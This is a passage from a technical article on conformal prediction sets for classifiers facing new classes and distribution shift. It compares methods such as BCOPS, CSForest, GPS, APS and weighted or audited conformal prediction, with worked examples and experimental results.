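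CSForest guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α for each class, which is only 90% when the target is 95%. Actual coverage in the experiments stayed close to 95%. The table covers test data that included new classes and shows the share of inputs whose prediction set contained at least one wrong label. For an input from a new class, every label counts as wrong.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
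|---|---|---|---|
| Density sets | 89.0% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary conformal random forest | 33.8% | 51.4% | 0.3% |
| BCOPS | 23.7% | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| CSForest | 9.1% | 26.6% | 0.0% |

On MNIST, CSForest gave an empty set to about 90% of the digits from classes never seen in training. The ordinary conformal forest was slightly more accurate than CSForest on the familiar digits when their proportions had not changed. The CIFAR-10 version of the task was so easy that it hardly distinguished the methods.

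Han and colleagues also tried CSForest with 200 training images of each digit from 0 to 5 and a test batch of only five images of each of the ten digits. CSForest labelled about 60% of the new digits and abstained on the rest. It also included a wrong label for about 42% of familiar digits. Density sets had an average error of 95% on the same measure. CSForest was therefore useful but unreliable with only twenty unlabelled images of new digits.

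### Making the accepted regions as small as possible

BCOPS and CSForest estimate a score and then choose a threshold. Wang and Qiao (2022) proposed a more direct method, the Generalized Prediction Set (GPS), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*. For each class, GPS learns a function that is positive inside the accepted region and negative outside. Training minimises the share of unlabelled test inputs inside the region while limiting how many labelled examples of the class fall outside. Another term in the objective encourages smaller regions.

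The numbers of inputs inside and outside a boundary are hard to optimise, because moving the boundary slightly usually leaves them unchanged. GPS therefore replaces each count with a hinge loss, a penalty that grows steadily as an input moves further to the wrong side. Each class is a separate optimisation problem, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

Wang and Qiao tested GPS on handwritten digits from postal codes, with 0, 6, 8 and 9 as the known classes, and on recordings of speech sounds, with "sh" as the new class. They set a 99% coverage target for each class and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

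| Method | New digits given an empty set | Labels per familiar digit | New sound given an empty set | Labels per familiar sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density sets | 3% | 2.69 | 25% | 2.33 |
| BCOPS | 47% | 1.47 | 68% | 1.84 |
| GPS | 65% | 1.26 | 98% | 1.46 |
| GPS with feature selection | 72% | 1.15 | 96% | 1.41 |

GPS gave smaller prediction sets than BCOPS on familiar inputs and abstained more often on new ones, but it also missed the true label slightly more often. On the speech data, its lowest coverage for any class was 97.6%, compared with 99.1% for BCOPS, although both had the same target. Smaller regions exclude more familiar inputs as well as more new ones, so the lower coverage probably explains part of GPS's advantage.

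The comparison also included a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around each class without using any test data. In one simulation it rejected 99.9% of outliers, slightly more than GPS, but on the postal digits it rejected only 8%. Outliers far from the known classes are easy to reject without seeing any in advance, but new digits resemble the known ones, and the unlabelled test data made a large difference there.

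### Learning from right and wrong guesses

GPS and its deep-learning successor, DeepGPS, train on a fixed dataset. *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, extends the approach to inputs that arrive over time. After returning a prediction set, the classifier guesses either one label or "out-of-distribution" and is told only whether the guess was right, not what the true label was. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines, where a gambler sees only the result of the lever pulled.

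The program, BanditGPS, gives each of the K known classes a score f_k(x) and returns every label with a score of at least zero. Part of its loss for an input is

λ × (average of [1 + f_k(x)]₊ over the K classes) + (1 − λ) × [1 + highest f_k(x)]₊,

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The average approximates the number of labels in the set. The term with the highest score approximates whether the set contains any label at all. The user chooses λ, between 0 and 1.

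Suppose there are six classes, and every label in the set has a score of 1 and every other label has a score of −1.

| Prediction set | Loss with λ = 1 | Loss with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| One label | 0.33 | 2 |
| All six labels | 2 | 2 |

With λ = 0, a set of six labels receives the same penalty as a set of one, so the program mainly keeps sets empty and does little to shorten the others. With λ = 1, every additional label adds the same penalty. In the experiments, lowering λ improved detection of new classes but enlarged the prediction sets.

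Both terms lower the scores on every input, familiar or not. The rest of the loss raises a class's score when a guess has confirmed that an input belongs to that class. No guess can confirm a class for a penguin, so nothing offsets the decrease, which is how the program can learn to abstain without labelled outliers.

Confirmations are more common for labels that the program guesses often, so it has to correct for this. If it guesses "dog" with probability 0.25 and is right, it counts that confirmation as four dogs. Three times in four it guesses something else and counts none, so each dog counts as one on average.

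For each class, average coverage over all rounds is at least 1 − α minus a correction that shrinks with more rounds and is larger for rare classes. Coverage may be poor early on. Wang and Qiao tested BanditGPS on three image collections, including CIFAR-10, where the six animal classes were known and the four vehicle classes were new. Even with λ = 1, BanditGPS detected new classes better and returned smaller sets than an earlier bandit method. That comparison is not very demanding, because the earlier method had no way to detect new classes and the researchers had to add empty sets to it. BanditGPS learned much faster when it received the true labels.

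The guesses are also a practical obstacle because the program draws them at random. Labels with higher scores are more likely to be drawn, but the program sometimes tries an unlikely one. This may be acceptable for choosing advertisements, but much less so for choosing treatments.

### A separate decision to abstain

In *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, a separate part of the model decides whether to answer, rather than the model returning an empty set as a refusal. If it decides to answer, another part produces the prediction set. The paper is mainly about hospitals, where a program might estimate a patient's length of stay in easy cases and leave the rest to staff.

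Training balances the expected loss from answering against a fixed cost of abstaining, δ, much as Chow's rule does. A "uniform acceptance penalty" then charges the model the same small amount, λ, for accepting any point in the space of possible inputs, whether or not training data exist there. If p(x) is the density of the training data at x and L(x) is the expected loss from answering, the model should answer only when

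L(x) < δ − λ / p(x).

With δ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the highest acceptable loss is 0.99 where the density is 1 and 0.5 where the density is 0.02. Where the density is below 0.01, the limit is negative, so the model never answers if losses can't be negative. This rule permits an answer in a sparse region if the outcome there is easy to predict, whereas a separate outlier detector rejects everything below a fixed density. That helps an unusual patient with an obvious diagnosis, but it is risky if the estimate of the loss is unreliable for unusual patients.

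This approach needs no outliers or test data. Training draws random points from the whole input space and penalises the model for accepting them. The paper reports that networks trained this way abstained more on out-of-sample images in a digit task. For photographs, though, a point drawn at random from all possible pixel values looks like coloured noise, and learning to reject noise does not necessarily teach a network to reject photographs of unseen classes.

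The separate decision also does not show the user why the model abstained, because it can abstain on both ambiguous familiar patients and unfamiliar ones. The coverage figure applies only to inputs the model accepts. It is estimated on held-out data, with a confidence interval, and the underlying theory concerns what happens as the amount of data grows.

### A symbol for labels not seen before

An empty prediction set always counts as a coverage error, even when the input belongs to a class never seen in training. Xie and colleagues avoid this with a "joker", an extra symbol that stands for labels not yet seen. Their method, conformal Good–Turing classification, includes the joker in the prediction set unless there is enough evidence that the new input belongs to a known class.

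Some of that evidence comes from counting labels. Suppose a face-recognition system has 999 labelled photographs, and 49 people appear in exactly one of them. If many people have appeared only once, the next photograph is quite likely to show someone new. The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1950s, estimates the chance of a new label as the number of labels seen once divided by the number of observations. Xie and colleagues add one to both numbers, which gives (49 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 5%.

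The user splits the total error allowance, α, between two kinds of mistake. With α = 0.1, the user might allow 2% for dropping the joker when the person is new and 8% for leaving out a known person's name. The 5% estimate exceeds 2%, so on this evidence alone the joker stays in every set.

The method can also use evidence from the photograph itself. It scores how closely the new face resembles people who appear at least twice, and computes the same score for the 49 people who appear once. If only nine of those 49 score at least as high as the new face, the 5% figure falls to (9 + 1) / 1,000, or 1%, which is below 2%, so the prediction set no longer includes the joker.

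The result can be a list of known labels, the same list with the joker, or the joker alone. Of these, only the joker alone means the same as an empty set read as "none of the known classes fits". Ordinary prediction sets cannot express "rabbit or something new", because they can only include or omit known labels. Returning the joker alone requires reserving part of α for wrongly ruling out every known label. Xie and colleagues suggest reserving nothing when new labels are fairly rare, and their automatic procedure also set this share to zero in the simulations. With that setting, the method never returns the joker alone and can only add it to a list of known labels as a warning.

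One test of the method used celebrity photographs of 2,000 people, with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled images and a coverage target of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target when there were few labelled images, because many test photographs showed people who did not appear in them. The new method met the target for every number of labelled images tested, and used the joker less as that number grew. The version that worked best adjusts the error allowances to the data, and its coverage guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. A version with allowances fixed in advance has an exact guarantee but gives larger prediction sets.

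The method assumes that the new input comes from the same source as the labelled data, so the joker is a poor substitute for the empty set in the animal example. Suppose the 999 labelled photographs include many examples of each of the six animals. No label appears just once, so the estimated chance of a new label is only 1/1,000, and the joker drops out of every set, including the penguin's. Counting rare labels can help detect a person missing from an incomplete gallery, but not a penguin that appears because the camera has been moved to Antarctica.

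### What each method needs

None of these methods needs labelled examples of the new class. They differ in what other information they use and in the coverage they guarantee for familiar inputs.

| Method | Needed besides labelled training data | Response to a new class | Coverage for known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOPS | A batch of unlabelled test inputs that includes outliers | Empty set | At least 1 − α for each class |
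| CSForest | The same, though a smaller batch can help | Empty set | At least 1 − 2α for each class, usually near 1 − α |
| GPS | A batch of unlabelled test inputs that includes outliers | Empty set | At least 1 − α for each class, if calibrated on separate data |
| BanditGPS | A stream of inputs and right-or-wrong feedback on guesses | Empty set | Close to 1 − α for each class, averaged over a long run |
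| Selective prediction-set models | A cost of abstaining and randomly generated inputs | Separate refusal | Estimated for accepted inputs only |
| Conformal Good–Turing | New inputs from the same source as the labelled data | Joker, alone or with other labels | At least 1 − α overall, counting the joker as correct for new labels |

An alternative to waiting for a test batch is to train on example outliers, collected from elsewhere or generated artificially. Wang and Qiao accept that this can improve detection, but point out that it sacrifices control over the average set size on the real test data. The examples may also differ from the outliers the classifier later meets.

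The need for a batch is the main obstacle for someone who has to classify one photograph at a time. For this case, Guan and Tibshirani suggest a compromise that compares each class with the density of the training data, but never lets that density fall below a fixed minimum. The method would behave like an ordinary classifier where training data are plentiful, and like a density set far from the training data, where the minimum would apply. It would give the input at 20 an empty set without any outliers to learn from, but it would again have to estimate how dense the training data are around each photograph.

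## The enlarged set as a sign of doubt

Returning many labels is right when the true label is among the classifier's options but the evidence for it is weak. If a photograph of a dog is so blurred that it could show any of the six animals, the full set of six labels is accurate because one of them is true and the picture doesn't show which. The same set is inaccurate for the penguin because all six labels are false.

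| Input | True label on the list? | What the picture shows | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | Yes | One class fits | Dog |
| Slightly blurred dog | Yes | A few classes fit | Dog, fox, cat |
| Dog blurred beyond recognition | Yes | Any of the six could fit | All six labels |
| Sharp penguin | No | No class fits | Empty set |
| Random pixels | No | No animal at all | Empty set |
| Dark shape, perhaps a dog, perhaps a penguin | Unknown | Known and unknown classes fit | No ordinary set is adequate |

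The dark shape needs an answer like "dog or something new", which is what the joker of Xie and colleagues provides.

Researchers often treat the classical reject option as returning all labels, as Le Capitaine and Frélicot do with Chow's rule. This reading greatly affects coverage. Suppose a classifier names one class for 90% of familiar photographs, is right about 95% of those, and refuses to classify the other 10%. Its coverage is 95.5% if each refusal counts as a full set and 85.5% if each counts as an empty one, although the user receives the same answers in both cases.

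### Three scores on flat and peaked probabilities

Prediction sets can grow on unfamiliar inputs even if nobody designed them to. For example, blurring photos of animals removes details that distinguish them, so a network may spread its probability more evenly across the labels, and more labels then pass the threshold. The number that pass depends on the nonconformity score.

With the plain score (one minus the probability) and the 0.2 cutoff from the animal example, the set first grows to at most five labels as the probabilities flatten, and then empties.

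Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS) in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. APS ranks the labels from most to least probable. A label's score is the total probability of the labels ranked above it plus u times its own probability, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn once for each input. If the probabilities are accurate, the scores of true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the threshold for α = 0.1 is about 0.9. The set is then roughly the shortest list of top labels whose probabilities add up to 90%.

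Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for low rank. The score of the label at rank r, with probability p, is

(total probability above it) + u × p + λ × max(0, r − k),

where the user chooses λ and k. The penalty is meant for problems with hundreds of classes, where APS may have to work through a long tail of improbable labels, in an order that is mostly noise, before it reaches 90%.

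Here are two sets of probabilities for the six animals.

| | Dog | Fox | Cat | Rabbit | Horse | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Peaked | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose RAPS uses λ = 0.2 and k = 2, and its penalties lead calibration to raise the threshold slightly, to 0.92. The next table shows the sets for u = 0.5. If the probabilities are accurate, the percentages are the chance that the set contains the true label, averaged over all values of u.

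| Score | Threshold | Set, flat | Chance | Set, peaked | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | Empty | 0% | Dog | 97% |
| APS | 0.9 | Dog, fox, cat, rabbit, horse | 90% | Dog | 90% |
| RAPS | 0.92 | Dog, fox, cat | 54% | Dog | 92% |

In the flat case, the classes ranked above "horse" have a total probability of 0.70. Adding half of its own 0.16 gives "horse" an APS score of 0.78, so it enters the set. "Squirrel" scores 0.93 and stays out. RAPS adds 0.4 to the score of "rabbit", which brings it to 1.02, so the set ends at "cat".

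Sadinle and colleagues proved that the plain score gives the smallest sets on average, but it keeps them small by missing the true label more often on the hardest photographs. APS aims for 90% coverage on each photograph separately. With the true probabilities, it gives the smallest randomised sets that achieve this. In practice the probabilities are estimated, so APS meets the target only approximately, though Romano and colleagues found that their method did well on conditional coverage compared with the alternatives. For a blurred photograph of a dog, APS is the best choice of the three.

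Because of the random fraction, APS produces empty sets for the inputs about which the classifier is most confident, so an empty set does not indicate abstention. For the peaked photograph, the score of "dog" is 0.97u, which exceeds 0.9 whenever u is above about 0.93, so the set is empty about 7% of the time. The set for the flat photograph is never empty.

RAPS has a different weakness. The penalty alone excludes every label ranked beyond k plus the threshold divided by λ, which is 6.6 in the example. In a problem with 1,000 classes, these settings would never return more than six labels, however flat the probabilities were. A smaller λ relaxes the limit, but a designer who tunes RAPS for short sets on familiar data also limits the growth that could reveal doubt on unfamiliar data. (A later section covers how far such sets grow in experiments.)

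None of the three scores enlarges the prediction set if the probabilities stay peaked. If the classifier gives a blurred image of a dog a 0.97 probability of being a cat, the plain score produces a set containing only "cat". APS and RAPS produce the same set, unless their randomization removes "cat" and leaves the set empty.

### Weighting the calibration examples

Weighted conformal prediction can enlarge a set even when the classifier is confident. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues designed it for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes (*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, 2019). The method "has become the standard tool" for this problem, according to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026). Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a counterpart for label shift, where the class proportions change instead.

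Each calibration photograph has a weight equal to the frequency of photographs like it in the new data divided by their frequency in the calibration data. If one in 11 calibration photographs is blurred, but six in 11 new photographs will be, a blurred calibration photograph has a weight of 6 and a sharp one has a weight of 0.5.

The new photograph also has a weight. Because the score of its true label is unknown, the method places that weight at a score of infinity, the worst possible case. It then adds up the weights of the calibration scores, from lowest score to highest, until it reaches 90% of the total weight. The score where it stops is the threshold. If the calibration weights add up to less than 90% of the total, the threshold is infinite and every label enters the set.

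Suppose there are 99 calibration photographs, each with a weight of 1, and the new photograph has weight w. The total is 99 + w, of which the calibration scores hold 99. They reach 90% only if

99 ≥ 0.9 × (99 + w),

which simplifies to 9.9 ≥ 0.9w, or w ≤ 11. Any weight above 11 therefore forces the full label set.

| Weight of the new photograph | Weight needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90th score |
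| 5 | 93.6 | 94th score |
| 11 | 99 | 99th score |
| 12 | 99.9 | None, so all six labels enter |

In general, the set is full when the new input's share of the total weight exceeds α. A weight of 12 out of a total of 111, for example, is a share of 10.8%, just over the limit. The same condition follows from the definition of a conformal set used in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023).

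This calculation does not use the six probabilities. A photograph with a probability of 0.97 for "rabbit" still gets all six labels if its weight is 12, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction would return "rabbit" alone. The full set here means that too few calibration photographs resemble the new input. More data may make the set smaller, since 999 calibration photographs of weight 1 would raise the limit from 11 to 111. A stricter target makes full sets more common, because at α = 0.01 the limit with 99 calibration photographs is only 1.

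Most of the growth from weighting is less selective than this. In the earlier mixture of 90 sharp and nine blurred calibration photographs, suppose the blurred ones have the nine highest scores. For a new blurred photograph, the total weight is 45 + 54 + 6 = 105, and the method reaches 90% of that, 94.5, at the 99th score. For a new sharp photograph, it stops at the 98th. Unweighted calibration would have stopped at the 90th for both. Sharp photographs get longer sets too, because the 90% target applies to the new mixture as a whole.

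Users rarely know the weights but can estimate them from unlabelled new inputs. They train a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p / (1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. If the calibration photographs all have p = 0.5, a new photograph's weight exceeds the limit of 11 when its p is above about 92%.

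Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. The task was to predict a number, so the prediction set was an interval. They created a shift by sampling some test points more often than others, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted points but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of shifted points to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

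Random forests sometimes estimated the probability p as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. This happened in about 2% of cases, so the researchers kept p between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the weights finite. Some intervals were still much longer with forest weights than with weights from logistic regression.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. By a common rule of thumb, its effective size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 90 weights of 0.5 and nine weights of 6, this is 99² / 346.5, so the 99 weighted photographs are about as informative as 28 unweighted ones. Coverage in the wing experiment varied more from one calibration set to the next, and the smaller effective size fully explained the extra variation.

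The method worked less well on images. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, used a classifier that had to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image had received. The images came from separate laboratory experiments whose conditions differed slightly. In each of 14 tests, one experiment supplied the new data and 13 others the calibration data. On average, coverage was 5.36 percentage points above or below the 90% target with ordinary conformal prediction, and 4.03 with weighting.

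Weighting removed only about a quarter of the error, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the rest to the difficulty of estimating weights for high-dimensional inputs. Their alternative uses labelled calibration data and unlabelled new data to learn a threshold that varies with the input, without estimating the weights. It reduced the average miss to 1.56 points with sets of similar size.

Even with exact weights, the guarantee holds only if every kind of new input can also occur in the calibration data and the true label is one of the classifier's classes. If a penguin input were given a very large weight, its prediction set would contain all six labels. That would warn the user that something is unusual, but all six labels would be wrong.

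### A second model that predicts failures

Weights measure how unusual an input is, and unusual inputs are not always hard to classify. Audited Conformal Prediction instead trains a second model, the audit model, to predict where the first will be wrong. It needs labelled examples from the new population. The experiments in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* used between 200 and 5,000 of them, and the main version works as follows:

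1. Split the labelled new examples into two halves.
2. Run the existing classifier on the first half and record whether its top label is right each time.
3. Train the audit model on these records. It can use the input itself, the classifier's probabilities, and the distance from familiar examples.
4. For each input, replace the probability of the top label with the audit model's estimate that this label is right, and spread the remainder over the other labels.
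5. Calibrate APS on the second half with these corrected probabilities.

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for a blurred photograph of a dog, but the audit model estimates only a 0.40 chance that "cat" is right. The remaining 0.60 could be divided among the other classes in proportion to the mistakes seen in step 2. If half of the photographs wrongly labelled "cat" showed dogs and 30% showed foxes, "dog" gets 0.30 and "fox" gets 0.18, which leaves 0.12 for the other three classes. With u = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9, APS returns "cat", "dog" and "fox". With the uncorrected probabilities, it would have returned only "cat".

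Coverage is at least 1 − α on average over the new population, even if the audit model is poor. The method requires no assumption about the kind of shift and does not need the original training data, though the experiments used that data for some of the audit model's features.

One test used the mixture of 90% ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 10% corrupted by a severe change of contrast. The table gives results with 2,000 labelled images, for the images on which the existing classifier was least and most reliable. The retrained classifier learned from scratch on half of the labelled images.

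| Method | Coverage, least reliable | Labels, least reliable | Coverage, most reliable | Labels, most reliable | Labels, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 45.8% | 3.55 | 95.0% | 1.48 | 1.93 |
| Retrained classifier | 81.0% | 6.70 | 91.7% | 5.41 | 5.59 |
| Audited | 88.8% | 8.28 | 89.5% | 2.45 | 3.53 |

Auditing nearly doubled coverage where the classifier was least reliable. Sets for those images grew by 4.73 labels on average, compared with 0.97 where it was most reliable. The paper describes the sets as reasonably small, but their average size rose by more than 80%. The sets for the least reliable images give little information about the class. Random sets with the same average size, 8.28 of the ten labels, would have 82.8% coverage, so the audited sets beat chance by only six percentage points. They are mainly useful as an accurate sign that the classifier is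 unreliable on these images.

The other test on real data was to detect tumours in tissue images, 10% of which came from a new hospital. With 2,000 labelled images, coverage for the least reliable group rose from 24.1% to 89.7%, while the average set grew only from 1.13 to 1.32 labels, so larger sets cannot explain most of the gain. The classifier was right about 17% of the time in this group, and because there were only two classes, the label it rejected was usually correct. The audit model could therefore replace a wrong singleton with a correct one.

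With only 200 labelled images, auditing covered 63.6% of that group, while retraining covered 85.8% but produced larger sets overall. The audit model learns from only 100 of those images, and the classifier gets most of them right, so there are few failures to learn from. An extension of the method sets aside some labelled data to choose between auditing and retraining.

The paper also offers versions that guarantee coverage separately for inputs the audit model classes as reliable and inputs it classes as unreliable. If the groups are instead defined by true reliability, the guaranteed coverage falls by (1 + α) times the share of all inputs that the audit model places in the wrong group, divided by the group's own share of inputs. For example, if α is 0.1, the audit model misplaces 1% of inputs, and the unreliable group makes up 10%, the guarantee for that group falls by 11 points, from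 90% to 79%.

An audit model could learn that the classifier is always wrong about penguins if someone includes labelled penguins. But step 4 would then move the probability from "rabbit" to the other five animals, and the prediction set would grow without becoming more correct.

### Training that lowers confidence

Auditing corrects a classifier's probabilities after training. Another approach trains the classifier to give flatter probabilities on unfamiliar examples. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) first trains a network normally, then continues training it on two objectives at once. One rewards high probability for the true label on the training data. The other, with a weight λ of 0.5, rewards equal probabilities for all classes on a separate "uncertainty dataset".

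To prepare for new classes, they fill the uncertainty dataset with unlabelled inputs from the new data. They don't have to remove images of known classes, because the training data pull the predictions for those images back towards the true labels. Nothing offsets the push towards equal probabilities for an image of a new class, such as a penguin. To prepare for misclassified inputs of known classes, they use held-out examples that the network got wrong.

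The ideal output for a penguin gives each animal a probability of one sixth. For a clear photograph of a dog that counts equally in both objectives, the ideal output gives about 0.72 to "dog" and 0.056 to each other animal. This is an average of certainty in "dog", weighted two thirds, and equal probabilities, weighted one third.

Whether this produces long sets depends on the score. If all the familiar photographs are as clear as the dog, calibration on the new probabilities gives these results, with the same RAPS settings as before:

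| Score | Threshold | Set for an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.28 | Empty |
| APS | 0.65 | Four labels nine times in ten, otherwise three |
| RAPS | 0.65 | Three labels seven times in ten, otherwise two |

The plain score keeps only labels with a probability of at least 0.72, so the unfamiliar input gets an empty set. APS returns most of the labels, but fewer than the flat probabilities might suggest. The training also lowered confidence on familiar photographs, which reduces the APS threshold from 0.9 to 0.65. For a blurred photograph of a dog, with equal probabilities for all labels, the APS set would contain the true label only 65% of the time.

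The plain score therefore suits the penguin, and APS comes closer to the right result for the blurred dog. If the network gives both inputs the same probabilities, no score can distinguish them. A designer has to decide which kind of input matters more, or use a separate test for novelty.

Choi and colleagues measured detection and accuracy, not the size of prediction sets. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect images from four other collections. Using its top probability as the measure of confidence, the network wrongly flagged 2.6% of familiar images when it caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones. An ordinary network wrongly flagged 72.1%. Accuracy on familiar images fell from 73.9% to 71.2%.

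The gain nearly vanished when the unfamiliar images came from the same collection as the known ones. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes as known and the other half as new, false alarms fell only from 68.8% to 67.3%, and accuracy dropped by more than six points. In both experiments, the uncertainty dataset contained the same kinds of unfamiliar images as the test data, which is a considerable advantage. Flattening seems to work well for images that look quite different from the training data and poorly for new classes that resemble the known ones.

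Results were better on images of tissue from hospitals absent from the training data. In this test, the network trained only on its own held-out mistakes. It was right 82.5% of the time on the 90% of images where it was most confident, compared with 70.4% for an ordinary network. On satellite images from later years, the gain was just one percentage point.

### Selective growth and the objection to full sets

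Lowering α enlarges prediction sets for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. A set of eight labels signals doubt only if the sets for other inputs are smaller. In the CIFAR-10 test, the retrained classifier with 200 labelled images returned an average of 9.16 labels for the least reliable group and 9.13 for the most reliable one. Coverage was about 91% for both, so the sets were valid, but users could not tell the groups apart by set size. With the same amount of data, auditing returned an average of 8.36 labels for the least reliable group and 2.89 for the most reliable one.

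A full set does not narrow down the label, which was already known to be one of the six, but it can help identify unfamiliar photographs if the classifier returns full sets more often for them than for familiar ones. Suppose 5% of 1,000 photographs are unfamiliar, and the classifier returns all six labels for 60% of those and for 2% of the familiar ones. There are then 30 + 19 = 49 full sets, and 61% of them belong to unfamiliar photographs. If it returned all six labels for 60% of both kinds, the share would be 5%, the same as in the whole batch, and a full set would provide no information about whether a photograph was unfamiliar.

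A program can act on this kind of information. Stanton and colleagues work on software that chooses which experiment to run next, for example in drug discovery. Such software tends to pick experiments far from those already tried, where its predictions are unreliable. Their method steers it towards experiments whose share of the total weight is low enough for the prediction set to exclude some outcomes. In many of their tests, this made the prediction sets more reliable without slowing the search. If an assumption is faulty, they would also rather the sets become wider than lose coverage.

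The objection is stronger when no fallback exists. The volunteers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, who had to choose a label themselves, gained nothing from sets averaging 91 labels. Even when a specialist is available, a full set does not show the cause of the uncertainty. Stanton and colleagues point out that conformal sets cannot separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty in the outcome itself. A set of all six labels may arise because the picture is badly blurred and a sharper photograph would help, or because the calibration data contain nothing like it and the user needs more labelled examples.

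## How abstention and set size are measured on unfamiliar inputs

The average number of labels per set can obscure how often a classifier abstains by returning an empty set or expresses doubt by returning several labels. Suppose two classifiers each receive 1,000 photographs of classes they weren't trained on, so every label is wrong. Classifier A returns an empty set for 500 of them and two labels for the other 500. Classifier B returns one label every time. Both average 1.0 labels per photograph, but a user who acts only on single-label sets would make no errors with A and 1,000 with B.

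The ambiguity score that Fern and Dietterich used, (labels − 1) / (classes − 1), has the same problem, since A and B both average 0. The score also depends on the number of classes, so ten wrong labels score 1 if the classifier has ten classes but 0.009 if it has a thousand.

### What each measure leaves out

In the table, C(x) is the prediction set for input x, |C(x)| is the number of labels in it, y is the true label and K is the number of classes.

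| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier abstention rate, γ | P(C(x) = ∅) over novel-class inputs | Empty sets on familiar inputs, and the size of the other sets |
| False labelling rate, FLR | Expected value of (novel-class inputs with a label) / (all inputs with a label) | Its dependence on how common novel classes are |
| Expected set size | Average of \|C(x)\| over a stated population | The spread of sizes, and whether the labels are right |
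| Coverage on shifted data | P(y is in C(x)) over shifted inputs | The number of labels needed to reach it |
| Singleton share | P(\|C(x)\| = 1) over unfamiliar inputs | Whether a shifted input's label is right, and wrong sets of two or three labels |
| Ambiguity | Average of (\|C(x)\| − 1) / (K − 1) | The same as expected set size |

A classifier that abstains on everything has a perfect γ of 100%, so γ is informative only alongside the share of familiar inputs that also get empty sets. Coverage on shifted data likewise has to be read with set size, because a classifier that returns every label has perfect coverage.

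The false labelling rate (FLR) is useful to someone who sees only the labelled results, but it depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the batch as well as on the classifier. Suppose a classifier abstains on 60% of penguins and 2% of familiar animals. In a batch of 900 familiar animals and 100 penguins, it labels 882 familiar animals and 40 penguins, so the FLR is 40/922, or 4.3%. In a batch with 500 of each, it labels 490 familiar animals and 200 penguins, so the FLR is 200/690, or 29%.

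### A constant average under growing shift

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) gives an example of an average that doesn't indicate a problem. It considers a classifier used in new conditions, such as different lighting, where new images are plentiful but unlabeled. The simplest way to recalibrate is to treat the classifier's top label for each new image as the true one. The paper calls this hard pseudo-calibration and uses it as a baseline.

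Their nonconformity score for a label is the highest logit among the other labels minus the label's own logit. The top label's score is therefore negative and every other label's score is positive, leaving aside ties. This fixes the average set size in three steps:

1. Calibration uses only top labels, so all its scores are negative, and so is the threshold.
2. On a new image, only the top label can score below a negative threshold. The set therefore contains that label or nothing.
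3. The calibration images and the new image come from the same shifted source, so the new top label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. It enters the set if it ranks among the lowest k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The average set size is therefore k / (n + 1).

This result does not depend on the size of the shift. With 5,000 calibration images and α = 0.2, k is 4,001 and the average set size is 0.80. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers changed contrast and brightness, moved the images and added noise. Over 41 levels of shift, the average set size was 0.8004, and no set had more than one label.

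Coverage still fell sharply. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results with those of a classifier calibrated with true labels for the shifted images. No set has more than one label, so the share of inputs given a single wrong label is the average set size minus coverage.

| Shift level | Coverage, pseudo-labels | Average size | Wrong singletons | Coverage, true labels | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
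| 0.3 | 70.0% | 0.79 | 9% | 80.2% | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 49.5% | 0.80 | 31% | 79.8% | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 29.1% | 0.79 | 50% | 80.0% | 5.06 |

At the strongest of these shifts, half of all images received a single wrong label. The share of empty sets gave no warning either, since it stayed near 20% throughout. With true labels, the average set size grew fivefold, which clearly signaled trouble. Set size gave no such warning with the threshold from the original, unshifted images, because the average set shrank from 0.91 to 0.83 labels while coverage fell from 76% to 30%.

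### Comparing methods at equal coverage

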